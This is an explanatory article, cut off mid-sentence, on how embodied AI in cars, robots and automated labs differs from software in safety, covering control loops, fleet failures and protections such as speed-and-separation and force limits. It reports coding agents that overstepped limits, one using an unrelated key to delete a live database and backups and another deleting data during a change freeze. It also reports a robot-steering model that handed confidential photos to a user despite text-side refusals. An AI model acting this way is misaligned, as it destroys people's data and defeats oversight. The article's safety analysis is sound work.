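# Embodied AI in transport, robotics and automated laboratories: how physical deployment differs from software in safety and in industry

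## What embodied AI is and how it moves machines

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through machinery. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Other examples include warehouse robots that pick up goods they have not handled before, and automated laboratories in which software chooses the next experiment and instruments carry it out. Software-only AI, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, produces text, code, images or actions inside computer systems. Its output can still lead to physical harm, since a person may follow bad medical advice, but only when a person or another machine acts on it. Most of the claimed differences between the two, in safety and in industry, arise because an embodied system carries out the physical action itself.

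*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, attributes the difference between embodied AI and other software to a feedback loop through the physical world. The software's output drives an actuator (the motor, gears and electronics that turn energy into motion), which changes the surroundings and therefore the software's next input. An error can grow through this loop before anything corrects it. The same image-recognition model may be harmless on a server but dangerous when its output steers a one-ton vehicle.

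A robot doesn't have to contain any AI. An engineer teaches a classical factory arm a series of positions, and the arm repeats them until someone changes the program. If a car door hangs ten centimeters to the left of its usual place, a painting arm still sprays the usual place. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie study of Chinese policy, define embodied AI by the ability to make its own decisions, adapt to changing surroundings and do varied tasks. The classical arm can do none of these. They also include learning from interactions with its surroundings, which is the loosest part of the definition because developers still do most of the training before a machine is deployed. The definition doesn't depend on shape, so a plain wheeled cart may qualify, while a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body plan) may not if it only sits at a reception desk and waves.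 Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer treat the category as a spectrum with fuzzy edges, which seems right.

In *Physical AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University, VerWey (2026) found that the field has no shared name. Some companies say "embodied AI", others "physical AI" or "generative physical AI". People who separate the terms usually make "physical AI" the broader one, so that it also covers systems that reason about the physical world without having a body. Most people use the two interchangeably, often in marketing. Nvidia, which sells chips and simulation software for robots, says that everything that moves will soon be an autonomous robotic system. The market forecasts that VerWey collects also show how loosely the terms are defined. Morgan Stanley puts today's market for humanoids at tens of millions of dollars and Goldman Sachs puts it at $6 billion, so the two banks are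 probably measuring different things.

### Once round the control loop

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. Its cameras record the table, and a sensor in each joint measures the joint's angle. Many robot hands also have touch sensors. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, says in its announcement *Introducing Helix 02* that the robot's fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams and that cameras in its palms cover what the head camera cannot see.

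The software uses these readings to estimate what is in the scene, such as a cup with its handle pointing left and a kettle beside it. The estimate can be wrong or incomplete, because clear glass may barely show up in the image and a camera above the table may not show whether the cup is full. The software then plans how to grip the cup, what path to take around the kettle and where to put the cup on the shelf. It converts the path into target angles for every joint, and drive electronics convert those targets into motor currents.

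When the arm lifts the cup, the cup is heavier than estimated and slips a little between the fingers. The touch sensors register the slip, the next pass through the loop tightens the grip, and the cycle repeats. On a humanoid, the movements of the arm and body also interfere with each other, because lifting the cup shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what the arm can reach.

The less often the loop runs, the farther the machine moves on old information. If the hand moves at half a meter per second and the software corrects its motion three times a second, the cup travels about 17 centimeters between corrections. At 200 corrections a second it travels 2.5 millimeters, and at 1,000 it travels half a millimeter.

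### From hand-built modules to learned models

In the older approach, engineers write a separate module for each step. A driverless car built this way has modules that locate the car, recognize objects, predict their movement, plan a route and control the wheels. A humanoid has one controller for walking and another for handling things. A state machine, a program that switches between fixed modes, joins them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. The innermost joint controllers commonly run at around 1,000 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), and the planner above them runs far more slowly.

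Figure describes the handoffs between modes as slow and brittle. It sells a rival product, but roboticists have long made the same complaint. An advantage of the modular design is that engineers can inspect what passes from one module to the next. They can check that the software found the cup before the arm moves. However, each new object or task may need more code, which makes more work for engineers.

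A vision-language-action model replaces much of this with a single trained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the approach to RT-2, a 2023 model. RT-2's developers took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. They wrote each movement as text tokens, so the network produced movements the same way it produced words.

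Kadam and Parsa write such a model as a policy $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$ contains the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ in words and the state of the robot's joints $q_t$. The output $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$ is an "action chunk" of the next $H$ commands, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible chunk. In the cup example, nobody has to program a separate step to locate the handle, and whatever the network has learned about handles is stored in its weights.

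Training on web data gives the model knowledge that no robot recording contains. *Helix*, Figure's earlier announcement, describes a robot that picked up a toy cactus when an operator asked for "the desert item". A classical program could have done this only if someone had foreseen the request.

The drawback is speed. RT-2 had up to 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service that the robot queried over a network, and produced one to three outputs a second. Action chunks partly make up for this, because the robot can carry out one batch of commands while the model computes the next. GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoids, takes about 64 milliseconds to compute 16 commands, which last 133 milliseconds at 120 commands a second, so the next batch can be ready before the current one ends. But if the robot runs the whole batch, the last command is based on images nearly a fifth of a second old.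 The robot can also jerk between batches if the new plan differs from the old one. Real-time chunking addresses this by keeping unchanged the commands that will run before the new batch is ready and fitting the rest of the new batch to them.

Many recent designs split the work instead. A large, slow model interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a numerical summary to a small, fast controller that moves the joints. In Helix, the large model has 7 billion parameters and the controller has 80 million. Helix 02 adds an even smaller third network, which handles balance and contact and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. *NebulaVLA* (2026) also separates planning from control, but its controller runs only about twice as often as its planner.

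| System | Large model | Faster controller |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 1–3 Hz | None; one network |
| OpenVLA | About 6 Hz | None; one network |
| GR00T N1 | 10 Hz | 120 Hz |
| NebulaVLA | About 10 Hz | About 20 Hz |
| Helix | 7–9 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Helix 02 | No figure given | 200 Hz for joint targets, 1,000 Hz for balance and contact |

Kadam and Parsa collected the rates for RT-2, OpenVLA and GR00T N1 from the original papers. They warn against ranking such figures, because developers measure speed in different ways and on different processors. The Helix figures come from its maker. The table does support a rough division between large models, which update a few times a second, and the parts that move the joints, which update tens to hundreds of times a second.

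This split affects the safety of people nearby. In Helix, the small controller issues about 25 commands for each update from the large model. If a child's hand appears beside the cup between two updates, the large model's latest update cannot have taken it into account. The small controller also receives camera images, so it may react, but only if it was trained to. Engineers also cannot easily interpret the numbers that pass between the two networks. Some designs use a link that people can read more easily. In Hi Robot, the upper model passes down subtasks in plain language, and in HAMSTER it draws a path for the robot's hand across the camera image.

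Large models can also run far from the machine they control. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model ran its main network in a data center and a small decoder on the robot, and took about a quarter of a second to go from image to action. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the latest version as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Embodied systems still use hand-built modules, and a learned model often runs on top of conventional motor control.

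### Roads, workplaces and laboratories

On the road, a self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras, radar, satellite positioning and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities are the best-known example. Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no training in dealing with such a car, and most never agreed to be near one. The obvious danger is a collision at speed, but a stopped car can also do harm, for instance by blocking an ambulance. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker's laser and an unlucky reflection can produce the same false lidar reading, so an attack and an accident may look the same in the car's sensor data.

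Robots in workplaces weld, paint, sort parcels and carry shelves, and companies are now trying humanoids on some of the same jobs. Traditional robot arms work behind fences, while newer machines share the floor with employees, who can be trained to work around them. A robot in a home would share it with children and visitors who lack that training. An arm can strike or crush someone, a gripper can drop its load, and a two-legged robot can fall over. Because robots make so many movements, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time: at 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on what the robot is holding, since a single dropped pan of boiling water can injure someone, while a hundred dropped parcels are only a nuisance.

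In a self-driving laboratory, robotic arms and pumps mix, heat and measure samples, and software uses the results to choose the next experiment. Few people are nearby, most of them are trained, and overnight the laboratory may be empty. The machine can spill a chemical, start an unintended reaction or release something toxic. It can also fail without anyone noticing. If a half-blocked pipette delivers too little liquid, the measurement comes out wrong and the software uses it to choose the next experiment.

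Safety engineers use the same terms for all these machines. An *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as places, speeds, weather or materials, in which the developer intends a system to work. A *safe state* is a harmless condition that the machine can enter when something goes wrong. A *safety function* is a separate, simple and certified mechanism, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that works even if the main controller is wrong. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

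For the robot with the cup, the operational design domain might be a well-lit kitchen with a level floor and cups under a kilogram. The safe state might be an arm at rest with its brakes on and its fingers still closed. A safety function might cut power to the arm's motors when someone presses a red button. The safety case would have to show, among other things, that the button still works if the vision-language-action model fails.

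### How many there are

The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), reported a record 5 million industrial robots in use worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the figure seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. These figures include machines that are not embodied AI. Rachman and colleagues note that most robots in use are still single-purpose machines that repeat tasks such as spraying cars or assembling circuit boards. The standard definition that the International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses requires a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes of movement, but not learning or cameras.

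The same statistics leave out much embodied AI, because the federation does not class driverless cars or drones as robots. It tracks professional service robots separately, with almost 250,000 shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Amazon alone reports a million robots in operation, and VerWey notes that some companies class warehouse machines as industrial robots while others do not. None of these totals separates machines that run learned models from machines that follow a fixed program, so the number of embodied AI systems in use is uncertain.

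Humanoid robots get most of the publicity but are still rare. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at roughly 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. Even if that projection holds, the humanoids shipped in 2026 will equal less than 2% of the number of industrial robots already in factories.

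## Why software safeguards work less well on machines

Suppose a coding agent changes a shop's website and the checkout page stops working. A programmer notices and restores the previous version, and the page works again a minute later. If the shop wants a person to check every change first, the agent can wait an hour for the answer without anything getting worse.

A driverless car at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 meters every second. If it had to wait three seconds for a remote reviewer to identify an object ahead as a plastic bag or a child, it would travel 87 meters before it began to brake. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 meters per second squared, would take another 60 meters. If the car hit the child, restoring an earlier version of the software would not undo the injury.

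Developers commonly use six safeguards against the mistakes of software agents. All six have physical counterparts, which are weaker.

| Safeguard | What it relies on in software | Counterpart on a machine | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | The environment is data, so a copy can be exact | Simulator, test track or mock-up | Exactness |
| Dry run | A program can compute a command's effect without applying it | Prediction of what a movement will do | Certainty about the effect |
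| Approval before action | The environment waits | Remote operator, or a person beside the machine | Time to decide |
| Pause | A stopped program does nothing | Emergency stop | The assumption that stopping is harmless |
| Complete log | The system records each command and its result | Recordings from sensors | Knowledge of the true outcome |
| Rollback | Someone can write a saved state back | Repair, cleaning or medical treatment | The original state |

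Some safety researchers sum this up by saying that guarantees in software turn into estimates on machines. A simulator estimates how objects will behave, a robot's log contains an estimate of what happened, and a filter that blocks dangerous movements works from an estimate of where people are. This is mostly right, but it overstates the reliability of software safeguards, which hold only if they are built properly.

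### Test copies and dry runs

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with robots to guide the design of Thea, a system in which a language model runs a robot by calling its skills one at a time. A coding agent can read the exact state of all its files, but a robot sees only a small part of a room at any moment and has to piece the rest together from memory. Without a full record of the room, nobody can make an exact copy of it for testing.

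Developers use simulators instead, which leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the world. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that safety assurances from virtual tests often fail to transfer, and that many of the most serious failures are too dangerous to try out for real. One reason for the poor transfer, according to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), is that the same command can have very different results after a small change in the robot's pose, the material it touches or the way it makes contact. For example, a robot may drop a wet glass when using a grip that would hold a dry one.

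A dry run shows what a command would do, such as how many customer records a deletion would remove, before anyone executes it. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) goes further with a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions, such as sending an email, in an outbox until the whole task has passed its checks. This reduced irreversible failures with only modest delay. Once a robot starts pouring acid, it cannot hold back the effects until later checks pass. It can predict the result beforehand, but the prediction depends on what its sensors detect. If the camera can't show that the receiving flask is already full, the robot will predict a successful pour and then spill the acid.

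Software test copies can also fail to protect the live system if an agent finds a key to it. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test copy at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent ran into a login problem, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds.

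### Approval and the missing exit code

People already approve less of what software agents do as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models and found that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A robot takes far more steps. The small controller in Figure's Helix sends 200 sets of joint targets a second, so a person can approve the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" but not each movement needed to carry it out.

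Asking a person for approval still works when a machine is slow and nothing gets worse while it waits. Thea has a tool for asking its user a question, for instance before it touches something personal, and the robot stands still until the user answers. A laboratory robot beside a rack of sealed tubes can do the same.

Software usually reports the result of an action. A command returns an exit code, a number that signals success or failure, and a failed test prints an error. A robot gets no such report when it closes its gripper, whether it has grasped the cup or missed it. Thea therefore uses a separate evaluator, which judges whether the action succeeded from the current camera image and a description of success.

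Wang and colleagues work out how much the accuracy of that verdict matters. Let each step succeed with probability $p$, let the evaluator judge correctly with probability $\alpha$, and let the robot try each step up to $k$ times. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which happens with probability

$$r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

The chance that the step succeeds and the evaluator accepts it within $k$ attempts is

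$$p^* = p\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}.$$

If a task has ten steps, each with an 85% chance of success, a robot that never checks its work completes the task 20% of the time. With up to five attempts per step and an evaluator that perfectly judges whether each attempt succeeded, it completes the task 99.9% of the time. The rate falls to 82% if the evaluator is right 90% of the time, and to 64% if it is right 80% of the time. An evaluator that is right only half the time lowers the rate to 14%, which is worse than not checking at all. A coding agent's operating system already provides a nearly perfect evaluator, while roboticists have to build one.

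The formula applies only if the robot can try again after a failure, as it can when it misses a grasp but not when it breaks a glass. Logs can also be incomplete after an accident. If a car's sensors missed a pedestrian, its log may show an empty road, and investigators need other evidence, such as a witness or another camera.

### What rollback requires

In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the state before it (*POLAR*, 2026). Many robot actions are reversible. For example, a robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can move it back, but if it drops a vase and the vase breaks, no further movements can restore it.

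*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets stricter conditions for exact restoration by software agents. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. For a machine, the record is incomplete, and no command can restore a scratched door. A workshop can repaint the door, but Waghmare and Sufi would class this as compensation, because the result differs a little from the original and the owner accepts the difference. Compensation in this sense may not exist for a serious injury.

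*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own memory, which its operators can always roll back, from the changes it has made to the world, which they can roll back only in part. The same distinction applies to robots. After a crash, a developer can restore an earlier version of the software on every car in the fleet, which may prevent another crash but cannot undo the harm to the people involved.

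Rollback is also less common in software than people assume. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Restoring a saved state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file that an agent had changed, they erased the edits a colleague had made since.

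PocketOS got its data back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, its cloud provider, Railway, had always allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion made by hand on its website, but immediately carried out deletions requested by a program. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both. Engineers can add an undo to software after an accident and protect every later user, but they can't make a collision reversible.

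### Three senses of "safe"

The six safeguards protect against different kinds of mistake, and a robot can be safe in three senses. Action safety is about the movement itself, such as avoiding collisions and keeping forces within limits. Decision safety is about whether the movement was right in the circumstances. Human-centered safety is about how people experience the machine over time, including whether they can predict what it will do and whether it stays out of their personal space.

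George Pappas, a roboticist quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. A robot could do either smoothly and without touching anyone, which would meet the usual requirements of action safety. A chatbot can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions wherever it comes from, but a robot has to judge an ordinary request by what is in the room, and the room may change after a person has approved the request.

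Some researchers argue that almost nothing guards decisions, but they are too confident that existing engineering handles action safety well. Thea has a filter that measures the clearance around the robot in four directions and limits how far its base may move, yet Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people among the problems they have not solved.

The evidence on decisions is better, though thin. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, describes an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude model steered a robot. When asked, the model photographed confidential material with the robot's camera and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. This is a single demonstration, reported by an institute that exists to promote research on the problem, but it shows that a refusal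 learned in conversation may not carry over to a robot.

The institute adds that chatbot companies can screen requests because they run their models on their own servers. Developers have good reason to run a robot's model on board, since a slow or broken connection could leave the robot without control. But running the model on board makes it harder for the developer to screen requests and easier for someone with access to the robot to tamper with the model.

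### When stopping is dangerous

A paused program usually sits in memory and does no harm. Some pauses do cause problems, such as when a bank's program stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. Database engineers solved this by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, but there is no equivalent for a car halfway through a lane change.

The safe state for a factory arm bolted to the floor is often motors off and brakes on. A drone with four rotors, however, needs power to stay up. If its motors stop at a height of 30 meters, it hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at roughly 24 meters per second, ignoring air resistance. To reach a safe state, it usually has to land, which takes working motors, enough battery and a clear patch of ground.

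Robots that balance have a milder version of the problem. ISO, the international standards organization, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and may become unstable without power. On the legged robot covered by Rainbow Robotics' manual *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, pressing the stop button makes the joints resist movement and stop accepting commands, so the robot may lose its posture and sink to the ground. This is gentler than a sudden collapse, but it could still hurt someone underneath or spill whatever the robot is carrying. Users also need to leave room for the robot to stop, up to about a meter on flat ground and more on a slope, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*.

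Some laboratory reactions give off heat and need a pump to keep them cool. If an emergency stop cuts all power, the pump stops too, and the mixture warms up, reacts faster and gives off more heat. A good emergency stop would shut off the supply of chemicals but leave the cooling on, so the designer has to decide in advance which parts must keep running.

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can put its passengers in danger. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to AP. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) of being stuck for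 nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road, with large trucks speeding past on both sides. The doors opened, but a police officer quoted by GDN Online said some passengers hesitated to get out because of the traffic.

Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a communication or software fault had triggered the cars' "safe stop", and that its designers may not have planned for so many cars stopping at once. This remains a guess. Four weeks later, Baidu had still not commented on the cause and regulators had paused new permits, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Whatever the cause, a safe stop works for one car because other drivers go around it and staff soon arrive, and it may not work when a hundred cars stop together.

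Pausing software can fail in a different way. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes an agent that deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on all changes. The freeze had not removed the agent's access. If the pause had worked, it would have been harmless, whereas pausing a car on a ring road may not be.

### One fault in every machine

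Wuhan also appears to be a case of *shared-software failure*, in which one fault affects every machine in a fleet because they all run the same software. A hundred human drivers in one city would rarely make the same mistake at once.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the operator can expect about one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If instead they all come from one shared fault that stops every car on one day in a thousand, the average is still one breakdown a day, but all 1,000 happen together, about once every 2.7 years, with none in between. One tow truck can handle the independent breakdowns, but no operator keeps enough trucks and staff for 1,000 at once.

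Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If $N$ cars each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars, the variance of the number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about eleven times as large as it would be if failures were independent. This ratio grows with the size of the fleet because of the second part of the formula.

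A shared fault doesn't always affect every vehicle at once. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all of the almost 4,000 robotaxis Waymo recalled over their handling of freeway construction zones had the fault. It appeared only when a car reached such a zone. By contrast, a lost network connection or a bad update can stop every car in the same minute. Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first, but this does little about an old fault that appears only in unusual situations.

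Shared software also has an advantage, since one correction can repair the whole fleet. But a correction sent over a network doesn't move a stalled car out of the road. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on robot safety, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection to every robot would make this faster, but attackers could exploit it.

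### A difference in kind or in degree

Both software and machines can cause irreversible harm. Alt and colleagues call direct action on the environment the most dangerous property of embodied AI because its consequences are often irreversible, but a leaked medical record can't be made private again either, and a thief may move stolen money out of reach within minutes. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that software agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half the ratings matched, and most of the others moved to a less reversible class. Agents may rarely use their tools with permanent effects, since Anthropic estimated, using classifications by its own model, that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible in practice.

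Robots also do many things that are easy to reverse, such as moving boxes, and these may need less caution than a software agent's sending a customer's data to a stranger. The narrower claim that embodied AI can injure or kill someone directly does hold, and restoring a backup cannot undo that harm.

Software can often do harm faster and more widely than a machine can. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's records in nine seconds, and a leaked file can reach any number of people. A robot arm can hurt only people within its reach, and the harm a car can do depends on its speed and weight. To hurt thousands of people, someone would need many machines or something more dangerous than the machine itself. Alt and colleagues give examples of both, including attacks with civilian drones and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound.

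Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* points out that robotics would create ways to cause physical harm without a person acting. The Physical AI Safety Institute shares this worry but concedes that frontier AI could still get a person to act more easily than it could control a robot. The limits on what one machine can do therefore provide protection for now, but they will provide less as robots become more dexterous and fleets grow.

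Every user of a chatbot depends on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all. The same is true of cars that share software, but the consequences are different and recovery can take more work, because each stopped car takes up part of a road and someone may have to fetch it.

The researchers who see a difference in kind have listed findings that would change their minds. These include simulators whose safety results reliably hold on real hardware, and models that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions and under attack without a separate layer to check them. The researchers would also reconsider if certification methods matured enough to cover learned controllers, or if existing tools could predict how robots affect one another in a shared space. One of their objections would no longer hold if models could recognize the purpose of an action from what they observe, without a person declaring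 it. For example, a model would have to distinguish chest compressions that may break a patient's ribs while saving the patient's life from an assault that uses the same force.

These problems depend mostly on how accurate a model, a simulator or a test can become. Better simulators make test copies more realistic, and better evaluators make logs more reliable. Judging by this list, much of the difference between machines and software is one of degree, even if the gap is wide today.

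None of the findings would give a reviewer more time, and in this respect machines do seem to differ in kind from software. Software can face deadlines too, as in automated share trading, but an exchange can suspend trading while people sort out an error, whereas nobody can pause a falling load or a moving car while a person thinks. Protection against such movements has to be in place before the machine starts and work without waiting for a person's answer.

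## How a machine is kept safe when its AI is wrong

Protection that doesn't depend on a person's response usually comes from a second, simpler system between the AI and the motors. This system can allow, slow or block each movement the AI commands. Suppose the model that controls the cup-carrying robot commands the arm to swing at 1.5 meters per second while someone is standing in the kitchen. If a limiter in the joint drives allows only 0.25 meters per second when people are near, the arm moves at 0.25 meters per second. A temperature cutoff on a laboratory heater works in much the same way.

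In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando writes that engineers should treat a model's output as "a proposal, not a command". Each proposal would state its limits on speed and force, the conditions that must hold before the robot moves, and what the robot does if a check fails. It would also expire, for example after 500 milliseconds, so that a delayed proposal couldn't move the robot after the scene had changed. A model in a data center could propose plans, but controllers on the robot would always keep the power to stop it.

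The simpler system doesn't depend on the task, which makes it much easier to certify. Nobody can list every output of a network with billions of parameters, but a speed limiter only compares two numbers. Engineers can work through the ways it might fail, such as a broken wire or a stuck relay, and design it so that each failure stops the machine.

Two layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the AI's proposed movements is dangerous, and the safety system misses 1 in 100,000 of the dangerous ones. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would then propose one dangerous movement a day, and the safety system would miss one about every 270 years. But if 1% of the dangerous proposals come from a fault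 in a camera that both layers share, and the safety system misses all of those, it would miss one about every 100 days.

### Fences, interlocks and emergency stops

The oldest protection keeps people away from the robot and doesn't require the AI to recognize them. A fence surrounds the arm, and a switch on the gate, called an interlock, cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate. A light curtain replaces the gate with a row of light beams and stops the robot when a hand or body breaks one. Engineers usually duplicate the circuit so that one stuck contact can't keep the motors running.

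An emergency stop often acts through the same circuit, but someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. That takes about a second, during which an arm moving at 1 meter per second travels about a meter, so the button can only be a backup. Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. For this reason, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) advises factories in *Physical AI Safety* to choose random points in a task, withdraw the robot's permission to move, and compare what it does with an approved plan.

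Fences don't suit a robot that works with people. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger when it made its move before the child's hand was out of the way. David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, cites the accident to show why lockout zones matter. Because chess players take turns, a light curtain over the board could have held the arm still until the child's hand was gone. A robot that passes parts to a worker all day needs protection that lets both move at once.

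### Keeping a protective distance

In speed-and-separation monitoring, a sensor measures how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows or stops before the two can touch. Robot safety standards calculate the distance at which it must begin to stop as

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

For example, a person might walk toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second, a brisk pace, while the robot moves toward the person at 1 meter per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop.

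| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m for $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ together |
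| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's own position | |

The total is 1.09 meters. The braking distance is half the starting speed times the braking time because the robot slows steadily to zero. More than half of the total comes from the person's walking, which the robot can't control.

If the robot has already slowed down, a person can come closer than 1.1 meters before it has to stop. At 0.5 meters per second, with the same brakes, it stops in 0.15 seconds and needs about 0.7 meters of separation. Many systems therefore slow the robot in stages as a person approaches.

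If the robot takes one second longer to react, the person covers another 1.6 meters and the robot another meter before braking starts, so the protective distance grows by 2.6 meters to about 3.7. In most kitchens and many workshops, a robot that kept this distance would hardly ever move while anyone was in the room. The calculation also has to use the longest possible reaction time, which may have no firm upper limit for a model that runs over a network. A slow model can therefore propose movements but can't serve as the safety function that stops them.

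Developers are nevertheless training large models to stop for people. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. When the company tested how precisely the model could time events in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Noticing a person that late would add about 2.5 meters to the protective distance, although the test did not measure reaction time. Google DeepMind warns that the similar feature in an earlier model is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Such a feature can prevent some stops by keeping the robot out of people's way, while a certified scanner provides the protection.

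### Limiting force and pressure

Some tasks involve contact, such as guiding a robot's arm by hand or taking a part from its gripper. For these, engineers limit how hard the robot can push and how fast it can hit. In a simple model of a collision, the body part acts like a spring, and the greatest force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which they meet, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. If both moving masses are 5 kilograms and the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per meter, a collision at 1 meter per second produces about 316 newtons, roughly the weight of 32 kilograms. At 0.25 meters per second, the force is 79 newtons. These values are only illustrative, but in general a robot moving at a quarter of the speed hits with a quarter of the force.

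Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons exerts 10 newtons per square centimeter through a pad of 10 square centimeters, but 1,000 newtons per square centimeter through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimeters. Makers of robots that work beside people therefore round the edges and pad the arms.

The limits also depend on where and how the robot makes contact. A thigh tolerates more force than a face, and a hand that can move away tolerates a brief knock better than a finger pinned against a table tolerates a long squeeze. Joint sensors can detect unexpected resistance and make the robot stop or back off. But engineers have to set the limits for the whole installation, including whatever the robot is holding. A slow, padded arm is still dangerous if it holds a kitchen knife, and a heavy load adds mass, which increases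 the force of a collision.

### Correcting the AI's command

The mechanisms so far mostly stop or slow the robot. A control barrier function can make smaller corrections, so that the robot carries on with its task wherever that is safe. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$, including its position and speed, that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ are the safe set. To keep the machine inside it, a filter requires at every moment that

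$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. When the AI proposes a command $u_{\text{AI}}$, the filter computes the closest command that meets this condition:

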